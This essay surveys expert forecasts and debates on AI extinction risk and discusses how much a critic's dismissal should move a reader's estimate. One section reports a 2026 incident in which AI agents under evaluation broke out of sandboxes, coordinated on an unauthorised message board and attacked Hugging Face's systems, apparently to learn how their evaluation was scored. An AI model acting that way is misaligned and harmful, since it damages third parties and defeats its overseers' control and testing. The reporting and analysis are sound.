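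A question about people's greatest worry is probably the most sensitive to the news. In the summer of 2024, with elections in Britain and the United States, misinformation came third in the UCL survey, and security risks accounted for 1.2 per cent of answers. Security would probably rank higher now. It is less clear that extinction would too, since people frightened by the break-in might write "cyberattacks" instead.

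The AAAI members' doubts about scaling may be the most outdated of these results. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* notes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are confident AI will be unable to do for long. But a researcher could drop those doubts, come to expect AGI, and still not worry about extinction because they think AGI will be controllable.

Each type of question bears on some of the six claims and says little about the rest:

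| Type of question | Who asked it | Claims it can inform | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ("how likely is it?") | Grace and colleagues | Claim 3 directly, and claim 1 if people answer above zero. Claim 5 only if the question assumes that developers carry on as now | Many people have no settled number |
| Plausibility ("could it happen?") | Michael and colleagues | Claim 1, if the outcome is as bad as extinction | People set different thresholds for "plausible" |
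| Top worry ("what worries you most?") | O’Donovan and colleagues | Claim 4, indirectly | Every worry except the first stays hidden |
| Policy preference ("should it slow down?" or "should safety research get more priority?") | Grace and colleagues, O’Donovan and colleagues, and the survey that Sandle reported | Claim 6 for questions about pace, claim 2 for questions about research | People can want the same policy for unrelated reasons |

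## Have forecasting records or structured debate settled the disagreement?

Neither has settled it. Since 2022, skilled forecasters and specialists have spent months arguing about human extinction in studies designed to help them persuade each other, and most changed their views little. Some of their short-range predictions can now be checked. The specialists' predictions about AI were more accurate, but participants' accuracy so far is unrelated to how likely they think extinction is.

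### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. The superforecasters had earned that title by accurately predicting events no more than two years away, mostly in politics and economics.

Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group and later in mixed teams. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they debated 59 questions, many of which covered several dates, and typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

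The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they rewarded written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, they also used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other participants will say. Hadshar notes, in a summary written with the institute, that people who do well at this also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds for distant ones.

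The question about extinction asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median answers were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts on existential risk in general gave a median of 4.75 per cent for 2100. For a lesser catastrophe by 2100, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the superforecasters gave 2.13 per cent and the AI experts gave 12 per cent.

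The typical superforecaster therefore rejects claim 3, at least for this century and for literal extinction. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to avoid existential risks. The superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only once, when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on these dangers. They seem to accept something close to claim 4 even though they think extinction is very unlikely.

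### Why so few people moved

Hardly anyone changed their mind during the tournament, not even the most active participants. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) treats this as the most puzzling result. Forecasters who respect the other side should treat its estimate as evidence, so months of argument should have narrowed the eightfold gap between the two sides' estimates.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when they are unlikely to face embarrassing feedback. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts only for distant dates, and overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk.

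The extreme long-range forecasts are easier to excuse than the overestimates of other people's alarm. Someone who expects the danger to come from machines that don't exist yet would naturally give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

The tournament's format can't have helped settle the disagreement. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought that 59 questions spread the arguments too thinly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him as saying that he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with. A sceptical participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, thought most people on the worried side had only a surface understanding of the field. If each side believes the other is poorly informed, it has a reason to ignore the other's estimate, though both may be wrong about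 how much the other knows.

Selection may also have raised the experts' estimates. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risks. But AI Impacts recruited far more widely and still got a median of 5 per cent, so selection probably isn't the main reason the AI experts said 3 per cent.

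Sceptics can point to the reciprocal scores, because participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of extinction from AI was 0.088 per cent. Among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, it was 0.24 per cent. However, Hadshar reports that the superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They belong to a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts, so they may have known their friends' opinions.

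Scott Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent before he read the results. He then lowered it to between 20 and 25 per cent, which was still several times the experts' figure. He joked that the participants' refusal to defer to each other gave him permission not to defer either.

### Eleven against eleven

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI risk. It used an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of 11, one sceptical and one concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group were experts recommended by people at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and in the wider effective altruism community.

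Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants didn't attribute the changes in their estimates to the arguments.

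Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming doesn't seem to explain it either. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that AI would outdo humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100.

They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected that in about 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

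The gap is much smaller over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Those outcomes are broader than extinction-level risk, so the sceptics haven't necessarily accepted claim 3. But they are much more worried than Yann LeCun, and anyone who cites their 0.12 per cent in support of his view should also mention the 30 per cent.

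The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of opponents. Questions about AI's economic effects, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

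The two groups disagreed partly about how to reason. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that arguments with many theoretical steps could predict the future. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected something similar once machines became much more capable than people.

A commenter on the institute's summary suggested that this difference follows from what each side is arguing, since sceptics can point out that AI has never wiped anyone out, while people who expect a break with the past need an argument for it. Another commenter replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever the reason for making them. That is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but it's less clear that it justifies one as low as 0.12 per cent, given that the same sceptics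 expected machines to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work.

### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers are much easier to persuade. In March 2026, an audience at Harvard University attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 attendees' answers from before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

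Among people with little prior familiarity, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The experts may have already heard the arguments, or the arguments may impress only people who haven't yet heard the best objections. Either could explain the result, so it doesn't show whether the arguments are good.

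The audience was self-selected, and there was no comparison group. Some people may have given the answers they thought were expected, or may have shifted back a week later. Participants also became more confident on average, and those who became more confident also tended to raise their estimates, although one evening can't have taught them much about predicting extinction. The survey is decent evidence that a public event can change what an interested audience says about AI, but a sceptical audience might have reacted quite differently.

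### How the predictions have turned out

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
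|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In each row, the experts' forecasts fitted the result between two and four times better. Multiplying the ratios from all four rows gives an advantage of about 65 times, but that multiplication is valid only if the outcomes were independent. All four depended on the same rapid progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four.

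The experts' advantage also didn't extend to every field. They predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. People who expect technology to advance quickly will look like better forecasters in fields where it does. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

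Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules don't help with forecasting extinction. For example, always predicting no change means predicting human survival every year, which would be correct until extinction occurred.

More results are due in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent. The institute has also announced a panel that will track experts' predictions about AI progress over time. Unlike a single survey, asking the same people repeatedly could show who notices and corrects their mistakes.

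### Forecasts for 39 tasks

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. They counted a task as feasible once a top laboratory could get an AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. The combined forecast gave all but six tasks at least even odds of being feasible by 2033. One of the six exceptions was solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

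A fair test of these forecasts would score the whole list, because one famous task can be as unrepresentative as one eminent researcher's endorsement of a claim. Researchers have also revised their forecasts in both directions. Between 2022 and 2023, they moved 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys earlier and the other 11 later. For 15 of 18 milestones that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, respondents to the later surveys gave later dates than the 2016 respondents had.

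Still, the tournament's scores suggest that forecasters in 2022 underestimated AI progress. This weakens the case of sceptics who argue mainly that machines will remain too limited to be dangerous.

### Does accuracy about AI carry over to extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between how accurately participants forecast AI progress and how likely they thought extinction was. A consistent pattern would have given readers some reason to follow the better forecasters. The study could have missed a link, because 38 questions are a small sample and the participants differed little in accuracy. Among members of the public who answered the same questions, however, the more accurate ones tended to give lower estimates of risk.

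The superforecasters' answers to a follow-up question give a better reason to doubt that the disagreement is mainly about capabilities. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent. Among the experts, it rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The experts' figure was still six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before. The follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, so the 1 per cent may overstate the risk the superforecasters saw from AI.

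A typical superforecaster who was wrong about the speed of AI would therefore have a reason to move towards 1 per cent, but not towards 20. When the institute contacted a few of the superforecasters again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, most kept their original estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten.

A forecaster could predict test scores very well and still have no idea whether people would notice a dangerous system in time. No one knows whether forecasters who are accurate over two years would also be accurate over 80. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on this question.

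Forecasters with good records also disagree with each other. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and also has a strong record, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent in March 2026. The tournament's superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1 per cent. Alexander suspects that Metaculus attracts more people who already worry about such risks, which would explain part of the difference.

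### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should stop relying on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that an estimate deserves trust if it rests on past cases, a sound theory or the forecaster's record, and that these estimates rest on none of them.

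An insurer can price a driver's risk from records of millions of similar drivers, but AI has no reference class, meaning a set of past events similar enough to supply a frequency. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, the sceptics compared AI with earlier changes in the world, most of them slow, while the concerned group compared it with the arrival of a cleverer species. These comparisons suggest very different probabilities, and there is no rule for choosing between them.

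Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but astronomers can estimate the danger from what they know about orbits and impacts. Nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of how superintelligent machines would behave.

Rare events provide little test of a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 0.38 per cent chance and another gives it 3 per cent. They therefore give survival 99.62 and 97 per cent. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio is 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03, which barely favours the sceptic. About 86 separate worlds would all have to survive to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

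This is a strong argument against treating any of the medians as a measurement. Grace replies that governments already bet on the future whether or not they write down a number. That doesn't make the figures more reliable, but it means that refusing to estimate isn't neutral. On the expected-value view, a precaution is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than *C*/*L*, its cost divided by the loss in a disaster. A government that rejects the precaution on this basis is acting as if the reduction were smaller than *C*/*L*.

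Suppose, with invented numbers, that each life is valued at $1 million, so the loss of eight billion lives comes to $8 quadrillion. A $10 billion research programme is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 800,000. If it removes only a hundredth of the risk, it is worthwhile whether that risk is 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent, and would be even at 0.02 per cent. A halt that costs $50 trillion would have to lower the risk by more than 0.625 percentage points. If it removes half the risk, it is worthwhile at 3 per cent but not at 0.38 per cent.

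Unreliable probabilities may therefore be good enough to support claim 2, while claim 6 can depend on differences that nobody knows how to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and the cheap programme is one. The method also becomes less trustworthy as the stakes grow. If *L* included every person who might live in the far future, almost any imaginable danger would justify almost any expense, and most people would rightly distrust the calculation.

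### One break-in, two readings

The two sides have drawn very different lessons from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, though both accept that OpenAI's agents attacked the company's systems without permission. The event had seemed like one that might bring them together, because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had said they would respond more to real demonstrations than to theory.

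LeCun told Forlini that the incident was "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". An OpenAI safety researcher also blamed the companies' poor understanding of security, but saw this as a reason to expect AI to cause great harm. Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, still puts the risk of extinction near zero, according to 环球网's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”几乎为零 封闭开发模式更值得警惕* (2026), a Chinese news report.

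OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company's offices investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

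These readings conflict less than they seem to. A better sandbox might well have stopped the attack, and the agents might still have had a tendency that their developers neither wanted nor understood. A danger can also be preventable, and many people who fear extinction think it is. LeCun must also assume that developers will keep building adequate barriers as the systems improve. His own description of the companies' security makes that harder to accept.

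The worried side also needs more evidence than this attack provides. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their evaluation was scored. That is far from seeking power, and even further from being able to kill everyone. Someone could reasonably take the attack as evidence that present agents are hard to control, yet barely change their estimate of extinction risk.

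METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents, which could help test both accounts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions they would ask, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove its cause. LeCun's explanation will look more plausible if stronger sandboxes alone end such attacks, and less plausible if agents keep searching for ways around their restrictions after developers have fixed the obvious holes.

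## How much should a critic's dismissal change your mind?

Forecasting records and months of structured argument have not settled the dispute, so readers will keep meeting accomplished people who dismiss claim 3, that the chance of extinction-level disaster is at least a few per cent. A dismissal should usually lower a reader's confidence in the claim somewhat. The size of the drop depends on how much less likely the critic would have been to dismiss the claim if it were true than if it were false.

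### What philosophers advise

Philosophers study a simplified version of the problem, in which two people disagree even though they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Such people are called "epistemic peers". In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues for the equal weight view, that each peer should give the other's conclusion the same weight as their own.

Christensen (2007) supports a similar position in *Epistemology of Disagreement* with the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends often split bills in their heads, and when they have disagreed in the past, each has been right half the time. Tonight one calculates each share as $43 and the other as $45. Neither is tired or drunk, and neither is unusually sure of the answer. Christensen thinks each should now regard the two answers as about equally likely.

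Christensen also argues that people who weigh the same evidence differently can't simply call both views reasonable and leave it there. Suppose two doctors must choose between two diagnoses. One is 65 per cent confident in the simpler theory, and the other is 65 per cent confident in the theory that fits the data slightly better. If the simpler theory calls for an excruciating treatment, the first doctor can't reasonably prescribe it while admitting that the opposite opinion has just as much support. He has to think that his colleague has weighed the evidence wrongly, or else move towards her view. The two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who compared AI with different parts of the past, were in a similar position, so if Christensen is right, they couldn't simply agree to differ either.

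Kelly (2010) objects in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* that people who follow the equal weight view end up looking only at the spread of opinion. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 10 per cent, and two careless people arrive at 60 and 80. On the equal weight view, they should split the difference, and 70 per cent becomes the reasonable answer for both, although nothing in the evidence supports it. Kelly thinks a reasonable person takes account of the original evidence as well as the disagreement, so someone who judged the evidence correctly may move less than someone who misjudged it.

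Jennifer Lackey (2010) argues in "A Justificationist View of Disagreement's Epistemic Significance" that how much a disagreement should change a person's mind depends on how much justified confidence the person had beforehand. In one of her examples, a colleague denies that two and two make four. His listener needn't become less sure of the sum, because her belief is about as well supported as a belief can be, and she knows that she is sober and sincere but can't be certain that he is. When a person's confidence has little justification, Lackey thinks a peer's disagreement should change it substantially.

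Each of these philosophers would tell a reader who can't check the technical arguments to move towards the expert's view. Such a reader has little of the original evidence that Kelly wants people to keep using, and Lackey's exemption doesn't apply because nobody's confidence about extinction is as well justified as their confidence in arithmetic. They would also tell the expert to move towards equally qualified people on the other side, because an expert who is confident that the risk is zero has no more reason to hold firm than one who is confident that it is 20 per cent.

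Moving halfway has a less clear meaning when the probabilities are small. Suppose a reader says 10 per cent and a critic says 0.01 per cent. The ordinary average is about 5 per cent, but the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is about 0.3 per cent. The ordinary average would still be about 5 per cent if the critic had said one in a billion. Instead of recommending an average, Elga asks what probability the reader would have given the claim before thinking it through, supposing that the reader and the critic would later disagree in just this way.

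Real opponents are also seldom exact peers, partly because, as King (2012) argues in *Disagreement*, people who disagree rarely have all the same evidence. Elga would normally adopt a weather forecaster's probability of rain as his own. But if he has secretly been seeding the clouds, he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about it. Anyone who quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2018 dismissal of worries about self-improving machines should likewise ask what he would say about present methods, a question he has since answered.

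Philosophers also disagree about how much disagreement should change your mind. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that anyone who accepts the equal weight view has to become less confident in it, because some of their peers reject it. Christensen admitted in an interview with 3:16 AM that he suspects he is slightly more confident in his own position than that position allows.

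### Holding the dismissal against the critic

A reader who already accepts claim 3 may be tempted to reason that the critic denies something true and so must be a poor judge. Christensen quotes the philosopher Richard Foley, who reasons this way when his opinion conflicts with that of someone he knows little about: "by my lights, the person has become unreliable".

Elga uses a horse race to show what is wrong with this. Two friends who judge races equally well watch the same finish, and each becomes confident that a different horse won. If the first friend were entitled to be 70 per cent sure that she was right, the disagreement would give her evidence that she is the better judge. After ten such disagreements, she could expect to have been right about seven times. Elga thinks it would be absurd for her to conclude from this that she has better eyesight, without having checked a single result.

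Christensen (2011) argues in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* that people must assess a dissenter's credentials independently of their own reasoning about the disputed question. A worried reader breaks this rule by dismissing Yann LeCun on the grounds that he has been wrong about extinction for years, and a sceptic breaks it by taking Geoffrey Hinton's current fear of extinction as evidence that he has lost his judgment.

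It is fair to judge critics using evidence from outside the dispute. For example, the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Readers can give less weight to the group's forecasts of AI progress because of that error, regardless of their own views on extinction risk.

The rule has to allow for absurd answers. Christensen agrees that if the friend in the restaurant had said each share was $450, more than the whole bill, nobody should split the difference. Elga says much the same about a forecaster who predicts a rain of eggplants. In both cases the listener could have said, before doing any sums or studying any weather data, that such an answer would be a mistake. Some sceptics evidently consider extinction by AI just as absurd, and some worried people think the same of any very low estimate. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, more than a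 thousand researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or above, and more than a thousand put it below, so someone new to the question would have no reason to call either answer absurd.

Elga has another reply to the worry that the equal weight view would leave people without opinions on anything controversial. He describes two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about many connected questions, so neither regards the other as equally reliable on this one, and neither has to give the other equal weight. People who disagree about claim 3 also tend to disagree about how fast machines will improve, whether machines will have goals of their own, and how well governments will cope. Elga's reply lets them keep their convictions, but it also lets the two camps ignore each other indefinitely. A reader who belongs to neither camp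 can't use it to ignore either one.

### A worked example

Claim 3 is that someone who weighed all the available evidence correctly would put the risk at a few per cent or more. Suppose a reader gives this claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and then a critic dismisses it. The reader thinks this critic would be 80 per cent likely to dismiss the claim if it were false and 40 per cent likely if it were true. The likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, so the odds that the claim is true fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and the reader's confidence falls from 50 to 33 per cent.

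Another critic would dismiss the claim 80 per cent of the time if it were false and 75 per cent of the time if it were true, perhaps because he finds the subject ridiculous or because regulation would hurt his company. The ratio is 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94, so his dismissal lowers the reader's confidence only from 50 to 48 per cent, even if he is as eminent as the other critic and more scathing.

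Enthusiasts should get the same discount. Someone who would endorse claim 3 almost as readily if it were false adds very little by endorsing it:

| What the reader hears | Chance of hearing it if claim 3 is true | Chance if claim 3 is false | Confidence afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discerning critic dismisses the claim | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| A reflexive critic dismisses it | 75% | 80% | 48% |
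| A discerning enthusiast endorses it | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| A reflexive enthusiast endorses it | 80% | 75% | 52% |

These percentages are guesses, but a person's other opinions can inform them. Gary Marcus rejects claim 3, but he accepts claims 1 and 2 and signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Someone who agrees with the worried camp this often would probably have accepted claim 3 too if he had found the evidence convincing. His dismissal should therefore change a reader's mind more than a dismissal from a critic who rejects everything that camp says. A safety researcher who thinks some of the field's fears are overblown is also more credible about the fears he still has.

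A discerning critic's opinion can also raise a reader's confidence in a claim. If the critic in the first row had looked into claim 3 and come away worried, the ratio would have been 0.60/0.20, or 3, and the reader's confidence would have risen to 75 per cent. The same verdict from the reflexive critic would have raised it only to 56 per cent. A critic's dismissal shouldn't reassure a reader who can't imagine any verdict from that critic making them more worried.

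Confidence in claim 3 is also different from an estimate of the risk. Suppose the reader thinks the risk is 10 per cent if claim 3 is true and 0.1 per cent if it is false. With 50 per cent confidence in the claim, they would estimate the risk at about 5 per cent. The discerning critic's dismissal lowers that estimate to about 3.4 per cent. It would take four such critics, judging independently, to bring it below 1 per cent.

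### When the critic gives reasons

A critic who gives reasons is more useful than one who only gives a verdict, because a reader can check the reasons and see which claims they affect. Perhaps the most fully reasoned criticism comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who object to using probabilities of extinction in policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

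Their case begins with the difference between inventing a method and putting it to use. A new AI model changes little until companies build products with it and organisations rearrange their work around them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Progress is slower still when mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while a program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself.

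Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the danger depends on how much power an AI system has rather than how intelligent it is. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence assume that very capable systems will gain dangerous amounts of power, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent systems from gaining that power. They propose audits, monitoring, limits on what each system can access, and fail-safes, all of which engineers already use elsewhere.

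They apply this to a well-known thought experiment in which someone tells a powerful AI to make paperclips and it consumes the world's resources to do so. They reply that a system would have to prove itself in less important jobs long before anybody gave it that much control. If a robot tried to steal paperclips after being told to buy them quickly, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A system might behave well in tests and badly later, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and say developers can use AI to help detect it.

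They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations settled the matter. This leaves claim 1 open. They support claim 2, though they would fund somewhat different research from what most risk-focused groups do. They decline to put a number on claim 3. They reject claim 4 because they think inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter more. They also reject claim 6, because they think restricting who can build AI would make those problems worse.

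In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop the position with a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the power seriously, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. Others take only the obstacles seriously and want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and his co-authors take both seriously. If AI discovers drugs faster than anyone can test them, for example, they want to ask how to speed up testing.

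Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they want early warning if it starts to automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written, which suggests agents can't yet do open-ended research. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve. They see alignment as only one of many defences, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

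*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a serious reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Scott Alexander and expects AI to automate its own development and then improve extremely fast. The group argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The most important users, in the group's view, are the AI companies, which need nobody's permission to use AI to build better AI.

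The AI Futures Project rejects the category of speculative risk. It notes that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war as well as AI, yet Narayanan and Kapoor don't call nuclear war speculative. It also notes that in early March 2020, some people thought a global COVID pandemic required too many unproven assumptions to worry about. The group concludes that being very uncertain about a danger doesn't justify acting as if we were certain to be safe.

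That conclusion is right, but Narayanan and Kapoor do propose defences, many of which would also help against misaligned AI. The point about companies is a stronger objection to their view, because they think the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, which is when developers are supposed to find bad behaviour before it does any harm. Still, the AI Futures Project's larger claim, that self-improving AI will soon overcome any obstacle, rests on the group's own forecasts, which a reader can't check any more easily than a critic's doubts.

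Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out what members of both camps agree on. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor, from the normal-technology camp, say their view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, within the next decade. The three members of the AI 2027 camp had moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later since April 2025. People on both sides evidently accepted that they could be wrong, while a critic who simply calls the idea ridiculous has not.

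A reader who finds one of these arguments convincing should give little extra weight to the authority of the person who made it. If the point about slow adoption persuades someone to lower their estimate of the danger, they shouldn't lower it again because two Princeton computer scientists believe the same point. Authority matters more for the parts of an argument that a reader can't judge.

### Does being called fringe predict error?

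On average, an expert's dismissal of an idea is evidence against it, though the best-known stories suggest the opposite. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. Most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century, until studies of the sea floor changed their minds. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942 a team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor.

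Both dismissals were partly right. Wegener's critics were right that the forces he proposed were far too weak to move continents. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, which used more energy than they released, but wrong about a method nobody had yet invented. AI has a similar example. Narayanan and Kapoor say the field for decades sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's systems.

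But people retell these stories because the outsiders won. Other geologists wrongly argued that the continents had separated because the Earth was expanding. Around 1970, chemists spent years studying "polywater", a supposed new form of water that turned out to be contaminated. Those failures are famous, but most rejected ideas are forgotten entirely. Suppose scientists reject 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are true, and historians later write about 15 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. Their readers would think that 60 per cent of rejected ideas turn out to be right, when only 2 per cent do. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed.

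A field's rejection of an idea is evidence against it, and the evidence is strongest when people in the field have tested the idea. Chemists, for example, rejected polywater after analysing it and finding impurities. Few AI researchers seem to have examined the case for extinction-level risk as closely, given their unfamiliarity with its terms in Field's survey, so their rejection of it would be weaker evidence.

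Critics don't agree that the worry is fringe. Two years after Sara Hooker called extinction a fringe topic, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the superintelligence view had become dominant in discussion of AI. All three may have been right, since Hooker was describing a conference and Narayanan and Kapoor a wider debate.

The long list of failed predictions of the end of the world has a selection problem. Every such prediction has been wrong so far, including those about Halley's Comet in 1910, but if one had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Predictions of smaller disasters are a fairer test, and some of those have come true, including warnings about COVID.

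### What a lower probability does to the case for precaution

Suppose a critic persuades a reader to lower their estimate of the risk from 10 to 1 per cent. That is a large change, but a 1 per cent risk can still warrant precaution. Engineers would close a bridge that had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing this year.

On the expected-value view, a precaution that removes a fixed share of the risk is now worth a tenth of what it was. The critic has given the reader a good reason to drop measures that were barely worthwhile before, possibly including a halt. A cheap research programme could still be well worth funding.

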